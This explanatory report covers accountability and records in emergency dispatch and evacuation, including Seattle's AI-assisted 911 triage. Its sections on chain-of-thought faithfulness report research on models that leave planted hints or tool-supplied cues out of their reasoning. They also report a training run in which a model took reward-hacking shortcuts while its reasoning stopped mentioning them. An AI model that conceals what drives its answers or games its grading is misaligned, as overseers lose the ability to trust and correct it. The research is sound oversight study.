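A late entry is still useful if it records both when it was written and when the decision was made. The delay matters less than what the writer knew by then. A reason written at 03:50, while the ambulance crew was still with the patient, is better evidence than one written ten minutes after a call, by someone who has just heard that the patient died.

### Who decided about west Altadena

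The Eaton Fire started near Altadena, in Los Angeles County, on 7 January 2025, two days before the mistaken Kenneth Fire alert. Zones east of Lake Avenue received several evacuation alerts, but zones west of it received none until nearly 3:30 the next morning, long after the fire had burned through the neighbourhood. All 17 deaths known when Firehouse ran the story were west of Lake Avenue.

The alert software's records can narrow down where the delay arose. Genasys, which supplies the software, said the system was working and no alert took more than 14 minutes to get from the county to people's phones. If so, the county sent the western alert no earlier than about 3:15, and the hours of delay came before that. Genasys had an interest in this conclusion, and the county had already complained about alerts reaching too few zones, so the full event log would be better evidence than the company's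 summary.

Even a perfect event log would not explain the delay, because the software records nothing when people don't send an alert. Nobody may have thought the western zones were in danger, a commander may have considered them and chosen to wait, or someone in the field may have asked for an alert and the request got lost between agencies. Who should have to explain the delay depends on which of these happened.

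The county said that its fire department, Sheriff's Department and emergency management office make such decisions together. More than eight months after the fire, Los Angeles County (2025) summarised the findings of the McChrystal Group, consultants who had reviewed the response. They found that county policies on evacuation warnings and orders were outdated, unclear and contradictory, and did not make clear who was responsible for issuing them. The consultants linked this confusion to a lack of clear documentation. First responders reported inconsistently from the field, over unreliable phone connections and on platforms that didn't connect with one another. High winds had grounded the aircraft that could have tracked the fire. The county also said that poor phone coverage may have kept some residents from receiving alerts, which is a separate problem from alerts not being sent.

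These findings show how a district could go unwarned without anyone deciding to leave it unwarned. The county's summary doesn't identify anyone who decided, or should have decided, whether to warn it. If the policies didn't clearly assign that decision to one person, nobody's log had to contain it. Under Bovens's definition, accountability requires an actor whom a forum can question, and there may have been no such actor for this decision. A forum can still question the officials who left the policies in that state.

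A decision log could have captured the hours without an alert only if someone had a duty to make entries about zones that were not yet under threat. An entry might have read: "22:30, west of Lake Avenue, no warning yet, last reported fire edge well to the east, look again at 23:00." If there was no entry at 23:00, an investigator would know whom to ask and about which half-hour. The consultants recommended changing the county's policies and code to make the roles clear. That has to come first, because someone must be responsible for keeping the log.

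### Dividing a score among its inputs

For a classifier such as the one in the 03:12 call, engineers often generate reasons by feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs. One widely used method relies on Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. The value for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

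Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's score given only the inputs in $S$. The method adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much adding $i$ changes the score.

Suppose that only two phrases matter in the 03:12 call:

| Phrases the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| "Not waking up" only | 0.35 |
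| "Snoring" only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.74 |

Adding "not waking up" first raises the score from 0.05 to 0.35, a gain of 0.30, and adding it after "snoring" raises the score from 0.15 to 0.74, a gain of 0.59. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.445. For "snoring", the gains are 0.10 and 0.39, so its Shapley value is 0.245. The two values add up to 0.69, the total increase in the score from 0.05 to 0.74.

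For Delaunay's stroke patient, deleting any single word hardly changed the score because other signs of a stroke remained. Shapley values avoid this problem. Suppose two signs each raise a score from 0.05 to 0.98 alone and to 0.987 together. Deleting either one lowers the score by only 0.007, so both look irrelevant. Each has a Shapley value of about 0.47, because the calculation also includes the case in which the other sign is missing.

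However, an engineer can't remove a fact from a call without putting something in its place, such as the average over many calls or the statement that the patient is awake, and the result depends on that choice. In the two-phrase example, suppose using the statement that the patient is awake lowers the score with neither phrase to 0.01 and the score with only "snoring" to 0.02. The value for "not waking up" then rises from 0.445 to 0.53, although the call, the model and the final score are the same. An attribution in an inquest file is therefore hard to interpret unless the file records which replacement was used. The number of scores needed also grows quickly, from four for two phrases to more than a billion for 30, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

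A correct Shapley value describes the model and can be misleading about the patient. If many of the cardiac arrests in the training data happened in care homes, the model may give any call from a care home a higher score. The attribution would correctly give "care home" a large value, even though the location didn't cause the arrests. Likewise, if the transcriber turned "not waking up" into "now waking up", the attribution would show how much the wrong words lowered the score, but not that the caller never said them.

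### Planting a hint to test a model's reasoning

Many language models write a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before they answer. It resembles a decision log entry written before the choice, and it would be very useful if it were a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that in fact produced the output. Researchers can't observe those factors directly in ordinary use, so they plant one:

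1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a line stating that option B is correct.
3. They pick out the cases in which the model switches to option B.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) applies this test to medical questions, using hints that sometimes point to the right answer and sometimes to a wrong one. In dispatch, a comparable hint might be a colleague's note in the call record that the patient "faints a lot".

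In the best-known early results, Chen and others (2025) found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts these figures and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of reasoning that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

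Young's keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An ambulance service that stored only the short explanation shown on the screen would lose most of these acknowledgments.

These percentages are approximate. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also works only if the hint caused the switch. Models can give different responses to the same prompt, so a model might sometimes have changed its answer without the hint. In those cases, the hint had no influence for the model's reasoning to mention.

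More recent research suggests that the usual test may be too easy because the hint is in the user's own message. A dispatch assistant would get much of its information from tools, such as a lookup of earlier calls from an address. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a person's preferences, such as their political views. The evidence appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

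All 15 models recorded the preference less often when the evidence for it came from a tool rather than the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer it from raw material. An instruction to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed one measure of the gap between tools and messages in seven models but widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less open about preferences in the user's message, so the smaller gap was not much of an improvement. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

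Gema and colleagues also asked another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect which answers a preference had influenced. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer helped it slightly when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. The questions concerned opinions, and nobody knows whether the same gap exists for symptoms and addresses. Still, an investigator reading a dispatch assistant's reasoning should be most careful about information the assistant looked up, and should compare the reasoning with the log of what each tool returned.

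Part of the explanation may be that the influence begins before the model starts writing. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of an AI monitor that read the whole text. An emergency service can run such a probe only if it, or an expert it trusts, has access to the model's internals.

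What an assistant includes in its written reasons deserves more weight than what it leaves out. If the assistant wrote that it gave a call lower priority because of three earlier calls from the same address, an investigator has a good lead and can test it by replaying the call without the earlier ones. But the earlier calls may have determined the priority even if the assistant didn't mention them.

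### When training changes the reasons

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of a training run in which the model sometimes took shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

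Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

This was a small training run and not part of any released model. Google also did a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

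A dispatch provider could have the same problem if it trained a triage model to write explanations that reviewers approve of. Reviewers would presumably mark down an explanation such as "the address has many false calls, so this is probably another", and the model could learn to leave out that sentence while still relying on the address. Before an ambulance service accepts written reasoning as evidence, it should ask the provider whether anyone graded that reasoning during training. Managers can have a similar effect on people. A call-taker who is reprimanded for writing "I was still typing the address" will probably give a more respectable reason in the next entry.

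### Trust in a logged recommendation

People may welcome records and reasons without testing them. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) presents Climate RADAR, which uses a language model to turn flood and heatwave warnings into recommendations for residents, volunteers and city staff. During a pilot in one city, staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. In response, the project team logged every recommendation with its time, the model version and the data sources. Staff then rated their trust at 4.4 out of 5 on average.

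Lim writes that the logging increased trust, but gives no earlier staff rating for comparison. In a user study shown in a separate table, trust among 52 participants was 3.38 with conventional tools and 4.41 with Climate RADAR. That study compared whole systems, and Climate RADAR also gave clearer instructions and lightened the workload, so the results can't isolate the effect of the log.

Even a proper before-and-after comparison would only measure how staff felt about the log. They could give the same 4.4 to a log that stored the wrong model version if nobody had yet needed to look it up. The city could measure traceability by picking 20 old recommendations, planting known errors in some, and recording how often people from outside the project could work out from the log what went wrong. A low success rate should reduce the staff's trust in the log.

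The system's design includes a better safeguard for citywide sirens and shelter openings. A person must confirm either action before the system takes it, and the system logs the rationale and the evidence. Those would be true decision log entries, and someone could question the person who confirmed the action. Lim doesn't report how many such entries the pilot produced or what they contained.

### The right to an explanation

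Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to ask for reasons when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system of the kinds listed in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

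According to Mahale, this right does not cover how the system arrived at its output. The duty also falls on the deployer, such as an ambulance service, while the provider, which understands the model best, has no duty to the affected person under this Article.

For the 03:12 call, the service could probably satisfy Article 86 in a few sentences. A model estimated the likelihood of cardiac arrest and displayed a warning after 48 seconds. The call-taker coded the call as a faint, and a fixed rule gave it second priority. The call-taker raised the priority when the caller said her husband had turned blue. The service could write all this from its logs and the call-taker's account without knowing why the model scored the call 0.74. The answer would be useful to the family because it would tell them that a warning existed.

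It is less clear that they could demand it. Article 86 gives the right to the affected person, and the man died, so a service might dispute whether his widow can use it. The service could also argue that the call-taker did not base the decision on the model's output, because the call-taker coded the call as a faint despite the warning. That argument is stronger for a call that the model scored 0.02, because no warning appeared and the call-taker relied entirely on the caller's words. On that reading, patients whom a model misses would have no right to learn that it had scored their calls. Article 86 also doesn't seem to help people who received no evacuation alert, because point 5(d) of Annex III doesn't mention public warnings. The start date for dispatch systems is also open to dispute, for the same reason as with incident reports.

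### What written reasons are still good for

A written reason commits its author to an account that other people can check. A dispatcher who wrote that a man had asked for water can't later say that the caller's calm voice was what mattered. If the man can be heard asking for water on the recording, the entry protects the dispatcher, even if the patient died an hour later of something else. Otherwise, a supervisor can question the dispatcher about that specific claim. The recording can't prove what the dispatcher was thinking, but reviewers can judge whether the stated reason was true and whether it was good enough.

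Entries are also more useful when there are many of them. Suppose dispatchers override 200 alerts in a year and give "caller says he is breathing" as the reason for 60. If hospital records show that six of those 60 patients were in cardiac arrest, the service has learned that the answer is unreliable and can teach dispatchers to ask what the breathing sounds like. This works even if some dispatchers actually decided on instinct, because the entries still show which answer they thought would justify an override.

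The model's own written reasoning can't commit anyone in this way, because nobody can question the model under oath or discipline it. An investigator can still check some of its claims, such as that the caller reported normal breathing, and a false one can quickly reveal a transcription error.

Written reasons probably work best for slow decisions. A fire commander may act within seconds of seeing a familiar kind of fire, but whoever sets an alert threshold has weeks to compare options and write down why one is better. In the imagined control room, a manager who chose 0.70 over 0.50 could write that catching ten more arrests would mean 297 extra false alarms, and that the service had too few ambulances to handle them. If the service later bought more ambulances, or found that the extra false alarms numbered closer to 100, the manager would have to explain why the threshold was still 0.70.

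## AI prompts on Seattle's 911 medical calls

In Seattle, a machine-learning model prompts fire department dispatchers to refer some 911 callers to a nurse instead of sending an ambulance straight away. Neither the department nor its supplier appears to have published the alert threshold for these prompts or the reasons for choosing it.

The supplier is Corti, the Danish company whose software the Copenhagen trial tested. Beekman (2026) reported in June, in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, that Corti's AI had listened to all the department's medical calls since December 2023. The department had not told callers or the public, and it confirmed the AI's use only in late May, two months after reporters began asking.

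### From quality checks to live prompts

Corti began listening to Seattle calls before the pandemic to test whether its software could detect cardiac arrest. In 2019, it signed an agreement with the fire department for access to 911 calls to train its model. Around the same time, the department rebuilt its call-taking process with custom Corti software. According to assistant chief Chris Lombard, the department at first used the AI only on completed calls, to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. Staff could review only a small percentage of calls themselves.

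In February 2022, the department and its ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), opened a nurse line for callers with minor problems. The Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer about 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to it. The live prompts followed 22 months later. Lombard said their purpose was to help dispatchers identify suitable calls more consistently.

### The path of a diverted call

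Suppose that a man calls 911 about a pain in his side. If the dispatcher diverts him, his call passes through several organisations:

1. A fire department dispatcher questions him, and the city records the call.
2. Corti's software analyses the call as he speaks. If it judges the call suitable for the nurse line, a message pops up on the dispatcher's screen. Nobody has said publicly who stores these prompts, or whether anyone stores the scores behind them.
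3. The dispatcher decides whether to transfer him. The department counts the transfers.
4. A nurse in Texas questions him again. AMR's parent company operates the call centre, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance*, and presumably keeps the nurse's notes.
5. The nurse gives advice, connects him to a doctor online, sends an Uber or orders an ambulance. If it is an ambulance, only AMR tracks how long he waits.
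6. If he reaches a hospital, the hospital holds the diagnosis.

The Seattle Times reports that most callers who reach the nurse line still go to hospital in an AMR ambulance. For them, the transfer changes who orders the ambulance and which rules apply to it, so the waiting time in step 5 is one of the most important facts about the arrangement.

A dispatcher who follows a mistaken prompt in Seattle may delay an ambulance for someone who is seriously ill, whereas one who followed a false alarm in Copenhagen sent an ambulance that nobody needed. The threshold formula from the Copenhagen discussion still works if $B$ is the benefit of diverting a minor case and $H$ is the harm of diverting a serious one. If the harm is 50 times the benefit, the software should prompt only when the probability that the case is minor exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. The nurse may catch some mistakes, which lowers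 $H$, but AMR faces no penalty if the ambulance that the nurse then orders arrives late.

### What a 32% rise in referrals can show

In a 2024 Corti news release, Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, credited the real-time prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In late May 2026, a department spokesperson told Beekman that the increase was 32%. If the department had been transferring 5,000 calls a year, the difference would be 900 calls a year.

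A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols, but a count of transfers can't confirm that. Transfers would rise whether the prompts led dispatchers to transfer minor cases they used to overlook or people who needed an ambulance quickly. They could also rise without any prompts if more people called. Suppose the department transferred 5,000 of 50,000 medical calls in one year and 6,600 of 55,000 the next. Transfers would be up by 32%, but the share of calls transferred would have risen by only a fifth, from 10% to 12%. Fire chief Harold Scoggins has described a rapidly rising call load, so higher call volume may explain some of the increase.

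Sayre had hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates, which is the only goal department officials are known to have had for them. He told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened, but still said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. Sayre may have had other results in mind, but in May 2026 Lombard said the department had no metrics to share on whether AI was improving outcomes for callers.

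In September, officials told a city council committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the program's effectiveness, but they gave no details (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). The university does not appear to have published any results by early December.

A good evaluation would need a comparison group. The researchers could suppress some prompts at random, as in Copenhagen, if the department agreed. If the department still has recordings from before December 2023, they could also run today's model on those calls, find the ones that would have triggered a prompt, and compare those callers with similar ones who called later. For either design, the researchers would need to know what happened to each caller after the transfer, and the city doesn't have that information.

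### Why the city can't link prompts to waits

Before 2022, AMR generally faced penalties if its ambulances missed the city's arrival times. When the nurse line opened, the fire department changed AMR's contract to exempt nurse-ordered ambulances from the time standards and the tracking. Scoggins told the council committee that such a call is "up to AMR to track", because the department has classed it as a less serious emergency and it is "now out of our system".

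The city might therefore know that a prompt appeared at 14:03 and that the dispatcher transferred the caller at 14:05, but not whether an ambulance came at 14:30 or at midnight. It can't work out how long prompted callers wait on average, or whether they wait longer than callers whom dispatchers transferred without a prompt. AMR can measure the waits, but no public source suggests that it knows which calls triggered a prompt.

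The city and AMR reasonably defend slower responses by saying that the nurse line generally works as intended, helping patients with less serious problems and freeing ambulances for true emergencies. But a service can set a longer time limit for minor cases and still measure the waits. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that some other cities have kept time standards for nurse-ordered ambulances and automatically upgrade responses that are running late.

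Few people who could have objected knew about the change. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the council's public safety committee in 2022 and supported the nurse line, said she would have objected if she had known the city would stop tracking these waits. Tim Burgess, a deputy mayor from 2022 to 2025, also didn't know and now thinks the change was a mistake. According to the fire department, long-term "blanket" contracts like AMR's don't normally need council approval.

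The city signed a new five-year contract with AMR in September 2025, so it would need the company's agreement to restore the tracking before the contract expires. Bob Kettle, who now chairs the committee, wants the city to track the waits and consider time standards for them. When Beekman asked Scoggins about this after the hearing, the chief replied, "We haven't asked that question. We can ask that question."

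The technical obstacles may be smaller than the contractual ones. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), which covers a different Corti product, mentions that the department, AMR and the city's receiving hospitals all use the same medical records software. This should make it easier to match a 911 call to a later hospital visit. Matching would still miss callers who never reached a hospital or an ambulance, who could include the people the AI system failed most badly.

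### Pamela Hogan's death and the OECD entry

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 in 2022. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling 911 back several times. According to her estate, she never received care. She was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, which both denied the allegations, partly because it is unclear exactly when she died and whether the wait killed her. AMR settled in the summer of 2026, which leaves those questions open.

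The live prompts began in December 2023, at least eleven months after Hogan's call. If that date is right, no AI prompt sent her to the nurse line.

The date rests mainly on Lombard's word, and Corti's chief executive has given a different impression, writing that AI has been part of emergency dispatch in cities like Seattle since 2019, "providing real-time, data-driven support". Lombard's account is more specific, and the chief executive may have been exaggerating for marketing or describing the custom call-taking software. A dated list of software versions and settings would resolve the difference, but neither the company nor its customer appears to have published one.

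The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an entry in its incident monitor, describes the use of Corti's AI since December 2023 as "contributing to delayed emergency responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit". The text is labeled "AI generated" and carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The entry doesn't name the lawsuit, but Hogan's is the only one Beekman's articles mention. The entry probably links the AI to her death only because the same news story mentioned both.

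The entry's broader claim that the AI has delayed responses could be true. If the prompts increased transfers, they put more callers under the contract terms that allowed Hogan's ten-hour wait. But nobody can confirm the claim without the waiting times.

A real case from 2024 or 2025 could easily have gone unreported, because the nurse in Texas and the ambulance crew may not have known about the prompt. Hogan's case became public through a lawsuit and a newspaper, and the department has not said whether its staff have filed any incident reports about the prompts.

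### The 2019 warning

In 2019, a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the fire department that experimenting with AI on medical calls would pose equity risks, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (5 November 2026). The officer knew of research showing that AI could worsen racial and gender bias, and recommended precautions, including a plan to share details with the public. The recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere".

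FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that the memo mentioned concerns about accents and disabilities. Scoggins told the council that the prompts depend on a caller's words, pace and tone. A model trained mostly on other people might therefore rate a stroke survivor who always speaks slowly, or a person who stays calm when frightened, as less urgent. An accent could cause the software to misrecognize a symptom. Nobody has shown that this happens in Seattle. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare the rate of wrong diversions between groups of callers, which requires knowing the callers' outcomes.

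The memo shows what the department had been told, but not why it went ahead without the precautions. Managers may have considered the advice and rejected it, a decision the department would have to defend. Or they may have forgotten it by the time the department moved from testing on recordings to using the tool on live calls, in which case it would have to explain the oversight.

Experts have called on the department to suspend the prompts until a public evaluation is complete, according to FireRescue1. The department does not appear to have suspended them by early December.

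### Reviews of the neighbouring systems

Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise social justice concerns, but nobody has reviewed the 911 prompts under it. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman, "I don't know how you escape a surveillance review."

It is odd that the AI prompts, which can suggest not sending an ambulance right away, have had no public audit, because the city has audited the software that dispatchers use alongside them. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022) examined the department's computer-aided dispatch system, which recommends what type of unit to send.

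After the newspaper's questions, Lombard promised that the department would be open about its use of AI. In an assessment dated 31 August 2026, the department publicly reviewed a trial of another Corti product, Corti Assistant, which transcribes conversations between paramedics and patients and picks out medical details. Paramedics tell patients about the software, turn it off if a patient objects, and check the transcript before the information goes into the medical record. People who call 911, however, are not told about the prompts and cannot opt out of them.

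Publishing the assessment lets outsiders find its weak points. It says paramedics should tell patients that none of their information "will be stored or accessed outside of where your official medical record exists", but it also says that Corti hosts the transcripts in its own cloud until an unspecified deletion date. According to the assessment, Corti also logs all actions on its own systems, so an investigator might have to ask Corti for the log. The 911 prompts could have similar problems, but there is no equivalent document to check.

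A city policy also directs employees to complete a racial equity review before using AI in a new way, according to The Urbanist. Using the prompts on more serious calls, as Sayre proposed, would presumably count as a new use, but it is less clear whether the existing prompts need a review. The mayor's office has said it will develop a public framework for governing AI and assess whether existing uses serve the public good, according to GeekWire.

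### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands," in which so many officials contribute to a government's actions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Many people affect what happens to a diverted call in Seattle. Engineers at Corti trained the model, and someone chose its threshold. Fire department managers switched on the prompts, and whoever negotiated AMR's contract dropped the tracking. A dispatcher transferred the caller, a nurse ordered an ambulance, and AMR decided when to send it. If the caller dies after a six-hour wait, each of them can truthfully point to someone else. Corti can say that a dispatcher made the decision. The dispatcher followed the department's protocol, the department left the tracking to AMR, and AMR met the terms of its contract.

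Bovens, whose definition of accountability requires an actor and a forum, describes several ways a forum can respond when responsibility is scattered, as it is in Seattle. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below, hold every member responsible for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. Judging each person individually is usually the fairest, but it depends most on good records, and Seattle's records are also scattered.

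The council committee questioned Scoggins, the department's head. This worked reasonably well for the prompts, since he could explain what they do and who may ignore them, but badly for the waits, because he could only say that tracking them was AMR's job. His department agreed to that arrangement, though, so a forum can question him about the contract even if he has no figures on the waits.

### Whether the dispatcher has final authority

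The department and Corti responded similarly to concerns about the AI. Lombard said the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" over each call. A Corti spokesperson said a trained dispatcher makes every determination and the company's role is to support that work, "not replace or override clinical judgment".

One danger in such arrangements is what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of a system over which they had little control. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room led operators to believe that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. The valve was stuck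 open, and much of the blame fell on the operators.

Seattle's dispatchers seem to have real control over the transfer. According to Lombard, the department doesn't penalize those who ignore a prompt. Individual dispatchers also continued to use the nurse line at different rates after the prompts began, which would be surprising if they all simply followed the prompts. The rise in referrals suggests that the prompts have some influence, but dispatchers can be influenced by a prompt and still make their own choice.

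The share of prompts that dispatchers accept would be useful evidence, but a high share could mean either that they defer to the software or that the software is usually right. A better test is how often they reject wrong prompts. If the software suggested the nurse line for 100 seriously ill callers, the dispatchers' authority to reject prompts would be protecting patients if they kept 90 of those callers off the line, but would offer little protection if they kept off only five. Nobody has published the share of all prompts that dispatchers accept or the share of wrong prompts that they reject.

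Dispatchers have no control over what happens after the transfer. They didn't choose the threshold, negotiate AMR's contract or decide to stop tracking the waits. A dispatcher could correctly judge that a caller's problem is minor, and the caller could still wait ten hours and get worse. Dispatchers' "final authority" therefore covers only one step in the path, and the phrase is misleading as a description of the whole process.

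The many-hands problem fits the public evidence better than the moral crumple zone. No report describes anyone blaming a dispatcher for following a prompt, and Hogan's estate sued the city and AMR. But if a prompted transfer ends in a death, the department and Corti have already said publicly that the decision is the dispatcher's. The dispatcher would then need a log of the prompt, because without it nobody could show that the software had suggested the transfer.

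### Records needed to trace one diverted call

The table lists the records an investigator would need for a call that an AI prompt helped divert today. "Undisclosed" means the record may well exist, but no public source confirms it.

| Record | Likely holder | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the 911 call | Fire department | Known to exist, retention period undisclosed |
| Words and sounds that the model analysed | Corti or fire department | Undisclosed |
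| Model's score, with its time | Corti | Undisclosed |
| Model version and alert threshold | Corti | Undisclosed |
| Prompt, and how long it stayed on screen | Corti or fire department | Undisclosed |
| Transfer to the nurse line | Fire department | Known to exist |
| Dispatcher's reason for accepting the prompt | Fire department | Undisclosed |
| Nurse's notes | AMR's parent company | Undisclosed |
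| Nurse's choice of ambulance, ride or advice | AMR or its parent company | Known to exist |
| City's own record of the ambulance wait | Fire department | Known to be missing since 2022 |
| AMR's record of the same wait | AMR | Undisclosed |
| Hospital diagnosis matched to the prompt | Nobody identified | Undisclosed |
| Incident reports about the prompts | Fire department, AMR or Corti | Undisclosed |
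| 2019 warning about bias | City of Seattle | Known to exist |
| Reasons for starting live prompts despite the warning | Fire department | Undisclosed |
| Review under the surveillance ordinance | City of Seattle | Known to be missing |
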